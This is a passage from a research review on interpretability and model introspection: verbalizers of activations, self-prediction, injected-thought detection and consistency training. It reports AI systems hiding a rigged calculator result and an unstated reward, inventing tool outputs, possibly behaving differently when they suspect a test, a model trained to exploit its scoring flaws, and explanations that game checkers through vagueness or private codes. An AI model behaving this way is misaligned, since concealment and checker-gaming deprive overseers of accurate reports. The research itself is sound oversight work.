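$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|} .$$

They added this direction only at the line break. When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line compared the man's hunger to that of "a ferocious mouse." By their count, the steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled. A stricter test replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located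 rhyme planning.

Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might just make a model more likely to write "mouse." A further experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Claude for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered Claude at a single token with the difference between the original and edited versions. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit contained no numbers, so it can't have promoted odd answers just by naming them. However, Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the effect did not seem to replicate on the company's public API.

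Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that Claude's choice depended on. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but draw a weaker conclusion from it. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond to it much as it would if it were told in the prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. The state may be a belief, a record of the instructions, or a tendency toward one kind of output, and steering would affect all three in the same direction.

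This weaker reading seems right, but it still grants that the word "reward" mattered in the description, because changing it produced a vector that changed the answer in the predicted direction. The experiment lacks a comparison with a false claim, and a random vector is too weak a comparison to settle whether the description was true. If someone wrote an invented motive into the description, edited that motive, and obtained an equally effective steering vector, the success of the original edit would be little evidence that the original description was true.

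Šekrst and Geld propose applying the method clause by clause. An auditor edits one statement about a state's role and compares the reconstructions from the original and edited text. If they are the same, the score doesn't support the statement, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If they differ, the auditor steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behavior changes as the statement implies. For the loan model, steering with the difference produced by changing "counted against the applicant" to "set aside" should turn some refusals into approvals. As with all steering, this result would show only that the direction can influence a decision, not that it influenced the original one.

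### A rigged calculator and suspected tests

Evidence that doesn't come through the NLA is more convincing, and one case from the audit of Opus 4.6 includes such evidence. A user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA, Claude had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's.

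The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, a separate method that estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude was still reading the problem. When Claude wrote its reply, that feature contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's result. The NLA's descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports the NLA's account of where the answer came from, but it does not test the references to deception.

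Some claims cannot be checked with a second method. Developers test models in staged scenarios, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one such scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, but chose not to. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Researchers cannot directly observe whether Claude represented the situation that way.

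Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should affect a model's suspicion that it is being tested, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly. They used the NLA to describe 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test.

- They compared tests with real use. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions raised a flag, and both were conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 test sets the rate was above 5%, and on seven of those Claude never voiced any suspicion.
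- They steered Claude toward or away from the idea of being tested. The readings rose and fell accordingly on all six test sets they tried.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 test sets to be more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same, although several of the changes were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld reply that any state that differs between tests and real use would pass these checks, including one that only encodes artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. This objection is strong against the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts, but weaker against the steering, because the researchers took their steering vector from two matching prompts, only one of which told Claude it was being tested. The NLA can evidently detect something close to "this is a test" when researchers add it, but that doesn't prove the same idea was present in every flagged response without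 steering.

The readings also miss cases. In the blackmail scenario, Claude sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, and it did so more often than the NLA flagged suspicion. A sample of fifty random tokens can easily miss one remark in a response of several thousand, but even at tokens right next to such a remark, the descriptions did not mention the suspicion. An auditor can use the readings to compare one test set with another, but a lack of flagged suspicion is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

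### Reading the state or recovering the text

A correct description may also tell us no more than the text itself does. Activations carry a lot of information about nearby words, so a verbalizer could reconstruct those words and then comment on them, as any reader could. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this text inversion. It is a particular concern for activation oracles, because more than half of their training examples ask for words near the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had already found that a system could do well on earlier benchmarks without access to the model's internals.

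To separate the two explanations, Jakkli and colleagues looked for places where the model wrote the same words but had different internal states. They gave Qwen3-32B math problems in two versions, one complete and one with necessary information removed. For example, one version gave the length and width of a pool, and the other left them out. Some neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to," appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions. The oracle received only the activations for those phrases and judged whether information was missing. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

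In another test, the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, but left the words that the oracle read unchanged. The oracle sometimes updated its answer correctly, and each time the new answer repeated a keyword that appeared just before those words. For example, when the model switched from an algebraic identity to checking the last digit of a product, the phrase "units digit" appeared right before the words the oracle read.

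An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop paper on these experiments, calls this a related confound. Qwen models avoid some subjects censored in China, and an oracle built from Qwen described what the model withheld. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more when it received no activation, which suggests that the oracle's training had partly undone the censorship.

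These experiments used the oracles released for Qwen3, so other verbalizers might extract more from a model's activations. In one test, the oracles did detect a steering vector for "pirate" that was too weak to visibly change the model's text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* retrained the oracles with text inversion in mind and describes the gain in ability as marginal.

Training can also reward NLAs for copying the source text. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They also trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the NLA. Much of a good reconstruction score can therefore come from the nearby words alone.

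The clearest evidence comes from models with a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* uses copies of four models, each fine-tuned to hint at "moon," "ship" or "snow" without ever writing the word. All copies received the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. The NLA named a copy's own secret word at 12 to 25% of the token positions in those prompts, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

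*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* provides another reply to the text-inversion objection by testing NLAs on vectors that no text produced. The researchers added and subtracted activations, as in the well-known analogy where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen." The NLAs named the expected fourth word in 80 to 87% of descriptions and almost never named the subtracted word. Text inversion is a serious objection to particular results, mainly those from oracles, but NLAs must do more than invert text. Secret words and analogies are still far simpler to read than motives.

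### Verbalizers on altered models

Auditors can reuse an NLA on fine-tuned copies of its model, as in the secret-word tests, but how well this works depends on how much the copy has changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences*, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed the activations of 20 secret-keeping copies slightly better than those of the original model. For Llama-3.3-70B, FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that brought out the trained behavior. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers had trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, the original NLA was unusable.

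The NLA can also name the right secret word by luck. The researchers subtracted the original model's activation from the copy's and had the NLA describe the difference. It often named the right word, but it mentioned "book" and "song" for nearly every copy, whatever the secret was. An auditor who didn't compare copies would have counted those mentions as successes when the secret was "book" or "song".

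Broader changes were harder to identify. One copy of Qwen had learned to give risky financial advice, another to give bad medical advice, and a third to encourage extreme sports. An auditing agent tried to work out the purpose of the training, and a judge graded its reports from 1 to 5. The reports averaged 2.67 when the agent had NLA descriptions of the differences, 3.18 when it had an activation oracle, and 1.80 when it could only question the models. A method that combines steering with simpler ways of decoding the same differences scored 3.55. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a passage, and the agent mistook this repeated opening for the main finding.

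A new verbalizer built from the altered copy can fail to detect the very concept the copy was fine-tuned on. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that failed in this way, and their wrong answers were usually confident. An oracle built from the original model could still detect the concept.

### What the transcript already tells a reader

Even a true description is of little use if it only repeats what a careful reader would find in the conversation. Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that Qwen3-8B seems to register but can't report. They gave it blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This suggests that the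 descriptions can reveal latent knowledge. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA has less to add when the reader is a strong model.

They also gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it reliably invented a result and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records." In honest transcripts, only about 1% of descriptions raised a false alarm. Scores varied so much between training runs that the test couldn't show which version of the NLA was better.

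Denamganaï made the comparison with the transcript exact. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and eight rivals that changed one or two claims, for instance from trademark law to copyright law. A judge had to rank the true account above its rivals. The score is the share of the possible improvement over a judge with unrelated evidence:

| What the judge read | Share of the possible improvement |
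|---|---|
| NLA description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| NLA description, Gemma-3-12B | about 25% |
| Conversation | 92 to 100% |

Matching a description to its conversation from among several was much easier, with scores of 58 to 74% for Qwen. Šekrst and Geld would predict roughly this result, since the descriptions identify a state well but are poor at ruling out false accounts of it. The test favors the transcript because the conversation itself determined which account was true. NLAs might do better on facts about the model that no transcript contains.

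One such fact is whether a hint caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen chose the wrong option, they removed the hint and asked again to find out whether the hint had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's description of the last square whether it had. Together, adding more layers, drawing on earlier tokens and rewarding accuracy improved most of their test scores, but not this one. Training beyond the first 100 rounds didn't improve this score either, and it lowered some of the others.

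They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. But in a similar experiment by Denamganaï on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, a simple probe could tell from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, even though the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. At least in those models, the activation contained the information and the verbalizer omitted it.

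Karvonen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using unexpected behavior they had collected from real conversations, such as Gemma's error about the function with inputs named `max` and `min`. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated whether the edit would change the behavior. In some runs it could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or labeled sparse autoencoder features, up to five times per case. The researchers had already run the edits, so they knew the correct answers.

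None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings. The tools' output sometimes corrected Opus's predictions but misled it about as often. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

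A description of the loan model's activation might well mention religion and refusal together, but Opus could have found both in the refused applicant's file. The description alone therefore wouldn't show whether the loan model had connected them.

Despite this result, verbalizers can still be useful for audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent investigate the copy of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system. By using an NLA and talking to the model, the agent could trace the model's odd behavior to those flaws without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In this case, training had put the decisive fact in the model's weights, and a single transcript showed only symptoms, such as chocolate in a recipe that didn't call for it. The NLA connected the chocolate to the scoring flaws, but it did not significantly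 increase how many such symptoms the agent found.

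## Can a model learn to explain itself better than an outsider could?

Activation verbalizers usually start as copies of the model they describe, which makes most sense if a model can describe itself better than other models can. For its letters, the bank could ask the model that refused the loan to explain the decision, or give a stronger model from another company the file and a thousand of the first model's earlier decisions. If the first model has privileged access, its explanation can draw on information that the second model can't get. Otherwise, its explanation is an inference like any outsider's, and the bank should use whichever model explains the decisions more accurately.

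### What would count as privileged access

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define introspection by comparing two models. A model $M_1$ has introspective access to a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model $M_2$, given $M_1$'s training data and the same question, does not. The statement "I am GPT-4o" will usually fail this test because developers put such facts into the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at multiplying three-digit numbers" fails if the training data contained many corrections of such calculations, since another model could draw the same conclusion from them. Without those corrections, it might pass.

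Current models seem to have little of this second kind of knowledge. For *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) ran a quick experiment asking recent models how capable they were. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on a capability index. The models barely changed their estimates even when they had web access and tools for testing themselves. Variengien suspects that they judge themselves more by texts about older models than by their own behavior.

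Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a weaker standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this standard is too weak. Their experiments concern temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model could correctly conclude that its temperature is high because its own text reads oddly, but anyone else who read the text could conclude the same. Song and colleagues therefore require the model to use a process that is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same resources. This standard is more useful for the bank because it tests whether the model's own letter is better than what an auditor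 could produce with the same resources.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own behavior. Suppose a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers quote the unfinished sentence and ask the model what the second character of its response would be. The model has to answer "u" without any written reasoning. Other questions ask whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money.

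Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. On new datasets, each model predicted itself better than the other did:

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
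|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was the stronger model, so greater ability can't explain why Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it. A lack of data can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

In a further test, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model already trained to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other questions. The new training did not involve predictions. Afterward, the model's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about its earlier behavior.

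Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To find the second character, the network first computes internally that it would write "Fuji" and then picks out the "u". Outsiders can't do this because they don't run the same network. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a network can't compute a whole review internally before its next token. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that a model may pass this kind of test in ways quite unlike introspection as people usually think of it, and self-simulation may be one of them. A model that simulates itself learns what it would answer, which a researcher can also learn by running the model, but it doesn't learn why it would give that answer.

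A model's advantage over an outsider disappeared in the test closest to explaining a decision. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also found no advantage in a similar comparison.

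Some of these results may be out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between 2024 and 2026, and found that 44% had largely disappeared. Most of those were failures that newer models no longer show. Newer models could well have overcome the trouble with longer outputs too, though the result from Karvonen and colleagues is recent.

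### Reporting the weights behind a choice

An explanation has to say what a decision depended on. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option $o$ with the higher score:

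$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i .$$

Suppose Macbeth considers only two of the attributes, giving natural light a weight of +80 and ceiling height a weight of −30. A condo with light 0.5 and height 0.9 scores $40 - 27 = 13$. One with light 0.4 and height 0.2 scores $32 - 6 = 26$, so Macbeth chooses the darker condo with the lower ceiling.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data never contained the weights. They estimated the weights that each model had actually learned by fitting a regression to its new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making the choice and to report only how heavily it weighed each attribute. Finally, they trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlation between the reported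 weights and the weights that the trained models used:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't be the source of the reports, because the original models' correlations were near zero. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reports account for less than 30% of the variation in the real weights. The further training raised that share to about 55% and also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

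This is good evidence that a model can learn to state its own decision rule, but weaker evidence of privileged access, because an outsider with 50 of the model's choices could estimate the weights with the same kind of regression that supplied the correct answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that the models may have reported stored knowledge about themselves without monitoring any decision as they made it. A loan letter based on stored knowledge could tell applicants that the model usually gives most weight to debt, but it could not reveal that a sentence about religion had changed the decision in one case.

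### Training a model on its own internals

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in 2025, went further and trained models to describe what happens inside a network. Their training needs correct answers, which they got from existing interpretability methods. An explainer model learns to answer three kinds of questions about a target model:

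- What does this sparse autoencoder feature respond to? The correct answer is a label from Neuronpedia, such as "city names". The explainer receives the feature's direction in place of a word in its prompt.
- What would activation patching change? The target model completes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the answer changes and what it becomes.
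- Did this part of the input matter? The target model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer has to say whether removing the line would change the answer, and to what.

Let $T(M,q)$ be the answer that the interpretability method gives to question $q$ about target model $M$, and $p_E$ the probability that the explainer assigns to it. Training minimizes

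$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p_E\bigl(T(M,q)\mid q\bigr)\bigr].$$

The loss for a question is 0.69 if the explainer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.9. Training changes the explainer but not the target model, so "self-explanation" here means that a fine-tuned copy of a model explains the original.

For the first kind of question, Li and colleagues trained several explainers on features of Llama-3.1-8B. They tested them on features left out of training and on full activations, which combine many features at once and which the training had not included. A language model graded the feature descriptions against the existing labels. Full activations have no labels, so their descriptions get a simulation score, as in the work on neurons. Both are on a scale of up to 100:

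| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B described its own full activations far better than Qwen or a 70B Llama model, almost nine times its size, did. On single features, the other two models were not far behind. On full activations, they did worse than a simple lookup of the most similar training feature, because they had learned to describe features but couldn't apply that skill to a new kind of vector.

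The untrained Llama-3.1-8B, prompted as in *SelfIE*, already scored 43.3 on full activations. That score is slightly inflated because Li and colleagues kept the best of five attempts for each activation. Still, Llama had most of its lead over the outsiders on this test before any training.

Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 89% of its final score on full activations, compared with 46% for Qwen.

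For the other two kinds of questions, the target was Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each explainer gave exactly the right answer, including what the new output would be:

| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it changed the answer in about half. This fits the low disclosure rates in hint tests, and the trained explainer did much better. But the researchers had to point to the hint and ask about it. An explainer trained this way might answer correctly if an auditor asked what would happen without the sentence about religion, but never mention religion unless asked.

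### Self-knowledge or compatible vectors?

These scores could all be accurate and still have nothing to do with introspection. Llama-3.1-8B receives vectors in the format it already computes with, while Qwen has to learn that format from scratch. On this interpretation, the experiment measures how well the explaining model matches the model being explained.

The 70B model allows a test of this objection. Before training it as an explainer, Li and colleagues ran both Llama models on ordinary web text and fitted a linear map $\Pi$ that turns the small model's activation into the closest match to the large model's own:

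$$\min_\Pi \; \bigl\|h^{\text{70B}} - \Pi\, h^{\text{8B}}\bigr\| .$$

Starting from this map instead of a random one raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. So at least 21 of the 37 points separating the large model from the small one came from the lack of a translation between the two sets of vectors. The other 16 could reflect self-knowledge or differences between the vectors that a linear map fails to translate.

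Llama-3-8B's score is even stronger evidence for the objection. The model predates the target and has different weights, but it scored 49.3 to the target's 49.7. If the advantage came from a model's special relation to itself, a close relative should have done clearly worse. Sharing the target's architecture isn't enough to score well, since the 70B model has the same basic design and scored lowest until its activations were aligned. Li and colleagues themselves propose that similarity between the explainer's and target's activations predicts how good the explanations will be.

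This makes the first result less mysterious, but a developer who wants descriptions of a model's activations should still train a copy of that model. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* argues more broadly for training models to interpret themselves, though it calls this an early research agenda. If a closely related model can read the activations equally well, auditors can also compare its descriptions with the original model's.

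The objection is much weaker against the hint experiment, where the explainers received only text and had no foreign vectors to decode. Qwen's 25-point lead there probably comes from self-simulation, because a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint. Binder and colleagues found no such lead in a similar test, and the reason is unclear. Their outsider, GPT-4o, was much stronger than the model it predicted, which may have made up for its lack of access.

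### Detecting an injected thought

All these models needed training before they could describe themselves well. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, asked whether models can report on their internal states without such training. Conversation alone can't answer this, because a model that says it is thinking about bread may be confabulating. Lindsey therefore used concept injection, which steers the model with a vector that represents a known concept. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might have injected a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

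Claude Opus noticed the injected concept about one time in five and never reported one in 100 trials without an injection, according to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own neural activations* (2026). Sometimes it also named the concept correctly. In other experiments, some models could distinguish their own earlier output from words that the researcher had inserted and presented as theirs. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

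The detection rate may be low partly because models don't report everything they detect. In Kulveit's *Latent Introspection* (2026), Qwen 32B wrote that nothing had been injected into its earlier context, although its intermediate layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which the final layers weakened. When the prompt included an accurate explanation of how language models could introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

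Singh and colleagues doubt that such results show introspection. To count as introspection, they argue, a report must meet two conditions. It must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain (privileged access). It must also come from a second-order process, one that represents something about the model's other representations, such as "my normal state was altered".

Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) computed labels from a model's activations on short sentences about good and bad behavior, then asked the model to predict the labels of new sentences from examples. The model did better than chance. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that received only the vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them, and the classifiers did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues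 instead used arbitrary labels unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label. Evidently the model had been classifying the sentences, which doesn't require access to its own activations.

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which of the two the model detected. They added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these prompts as injections. That alone doesn't show that the models couldn't tell the two apart,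 since the only other option was to report nothing. But when the researchers added "textual manipulation" as an answer, Llama still performed near chance, mostly choosing injection, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude's internal activations, which are not available outside Anthropic. They don't conclude that models lack introspection. Kulveit's results also suggest that models detect more than a general disturbance. Kulveit injected nine different concepts into Qwen, and the concept Qwen named carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected one. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts every time would take about 3.2 bits, so Qwen was often wrong, but a model that detected only a general disturbance would score zero.

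Their second condition seems stricter than an explanation requires. Singh and colleagues describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold. It could be very reliable without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. An equally simple mechanism would serve an applicant well if it reliably reported when religion had affected a decision. A report that something was unusual would not help the applicant. Even a model that always recognized an injected "bread" would have done so with a strong artificial signal, which an ordinary refusal does not contain.

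In December, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research in *LLM Introspection* and repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. The results are "fairly messy", and Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Models have also learned to deny having mental states, which affects how they answer. The most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' models, whose activations outsiders can't alter. Shiller therefore argues that it is up to researchers at those companies to show that their models differ from the open ones.

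### Rewarding explanations that come true

Training might make models' explanations more faithful, even if the models have little introspection to start with. Plunkett et al. and Li et al. both obtained large gains by supplying correct answers. Nobody has correct answers for most decisions, but a developer can still check whether a model's explanation agrees with its behavior.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should train language models for self-consistency, describe how to turn such checks into a training objective. Ordinary training scores each output separately. They add a function $\phi$ that compares several outputs and equals 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. With $J(\theta)$ for the ordinary objective of a model with weights $\theta$, training then maximizes

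$$J(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi] ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

Suppose the bank's letter says that the model refused the loan because the applicant's debts were 41% of income, above the limit of 40%. A program changes only the debts, to 30%, and runs the model again. If the model now approves the loan, $\phi$ is 0. If it still refuses, $\phi$ is −1, and training makes that combination of letter and decision less likely. The program could also change only the sentence about religion. The letter implies that the model should then still refuse the loan.

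When the letter doesn't match the decisions, training can change either one. Pres and colleagues call it self-description when the letter changes to describe the decisions, and self-alignment when the decisions change to follow the letter. If the letter cites only debt but religion sometimes affects the decision, self-description would add religion to the letter, while self-alignment would remove its influence on the decision. The bank would presumably want self-alignment here, and it should know which of the two its training produces. According to MIT CSAIL, making models fit short explanations also constrains them in a way that makes their behavior more predictable.

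Training could also reward simulatability. A letter would receive a higher reward the more it helped a second model predict the decisions on altered applications. The hint training by Li and colleagues is similar, but there the explainer makes the prediction itself and learns from the correct result.

### Learning to satisfy the checker

Any such reward favors explanations that pass the check, even if they are unfaithful. The simplest way to pass without being faithful is to be vague. If the bank's letter gives "a combination of financial factors" as the reason, no altered application can contradict it. Pres and colleagues warn that models could settle on overly cautious behavior of this kind, and propose combining consistency training with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers.

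Rare causes are a worse problem than vagueness, which the applicant can at least see. Suppose the earlier model, which decides 95 of every 100 applications on the debt ratio and lets religion tip the other five, can't tell which five those are. If its letters always mention religion, they are wrong 95 times, and if they never do, they are wrong five times. Training for consistency would teach it to leave religion out every time. If the program that alters the applications never changes the sentence about religion, the letters get a perfect score despite the omission. A developer can reduce this problem by testing sensitive attributes far more often than they would come up by chance, but only for attributes that someone has thought of.

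An explainer trained on an interpretability method's answers also learns the method's blind spots. Li and colleagues' explainer scored 45.1 on simulation, slightly above the 43.3 of the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on, probably because it averaged out random errors in the labels. More training can't average out an error that all the labels share. The labels describe only what activates a feature, so an explainer trained on them would learn to leave out a feature's effects, such as those of the neuron that adds "John".

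When a reward is based on another model's predictions, the two models can develop a private code if both keep learning, as a rationale writer and its classifier can. Freezing the predictor removes much of that risk, but the letter writer can still learn phrases that happen to push this one predictor toward the right answer.

Self-alignment can make a model worse even when its explanation ends up true. Pres and colleagues cite experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic. A model that usually gives in to the user can become consistent by always giving in, and the explanation "I agree with whatever the user believes" would then be accurate.

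The best protection is a test that was not used in training. Li and colleagues insist that in high-stakes uses, people must always validate a model's self-descriptions with more rigorous methods, such as experiments on its internals. The bank could train its model to write letters that predict its decisions on altered applications, then audit those letters with activation patching, which the training never rewarded. If the letters kept getting better at predicting decisions but did no better in the patching audit, the model would have learned to pass the training check without describing its computation more faithfully.

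## How can an explanation be checked against the computation behind the answer?

Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought. The December update also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a reader is less likely to catch a problem in it. The Claude result doesn't measure how often the model leaves out reasoning in ordinary use. But if a loan model can reach a decision without any written steps, its letter may be the only account of that decision, and the only way to check how the model decided is to examine its internal computation.

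A letter can also be true without being based on the computation it describes. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant because of debts, then writes the letter based on what a typical bank would object to in such a file. The letter would probably cite debts and be correct. If the postcode decided the next case, a letter citing debts for the same reason would be wrong. An auditor may therefore want to check both whether the letter describes the decision correctly and whether the model used the causes of the decision to write it.

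### Tracing an answer with an attribution graph

To check a model's explanation, an auditor needs an account of the computation that doesn't come from the model's own words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such accounts for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how internal features influenced one another as the model produced a single output token.

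Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a substitute for the network's MLPs, with 30 million features much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, the software copies the original model's attention patterns and adds an error term wherever the substitute differs from the original. It then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and removes the weak connections. People then group the remaining features by meaning.

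For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, without going through the Texas features.

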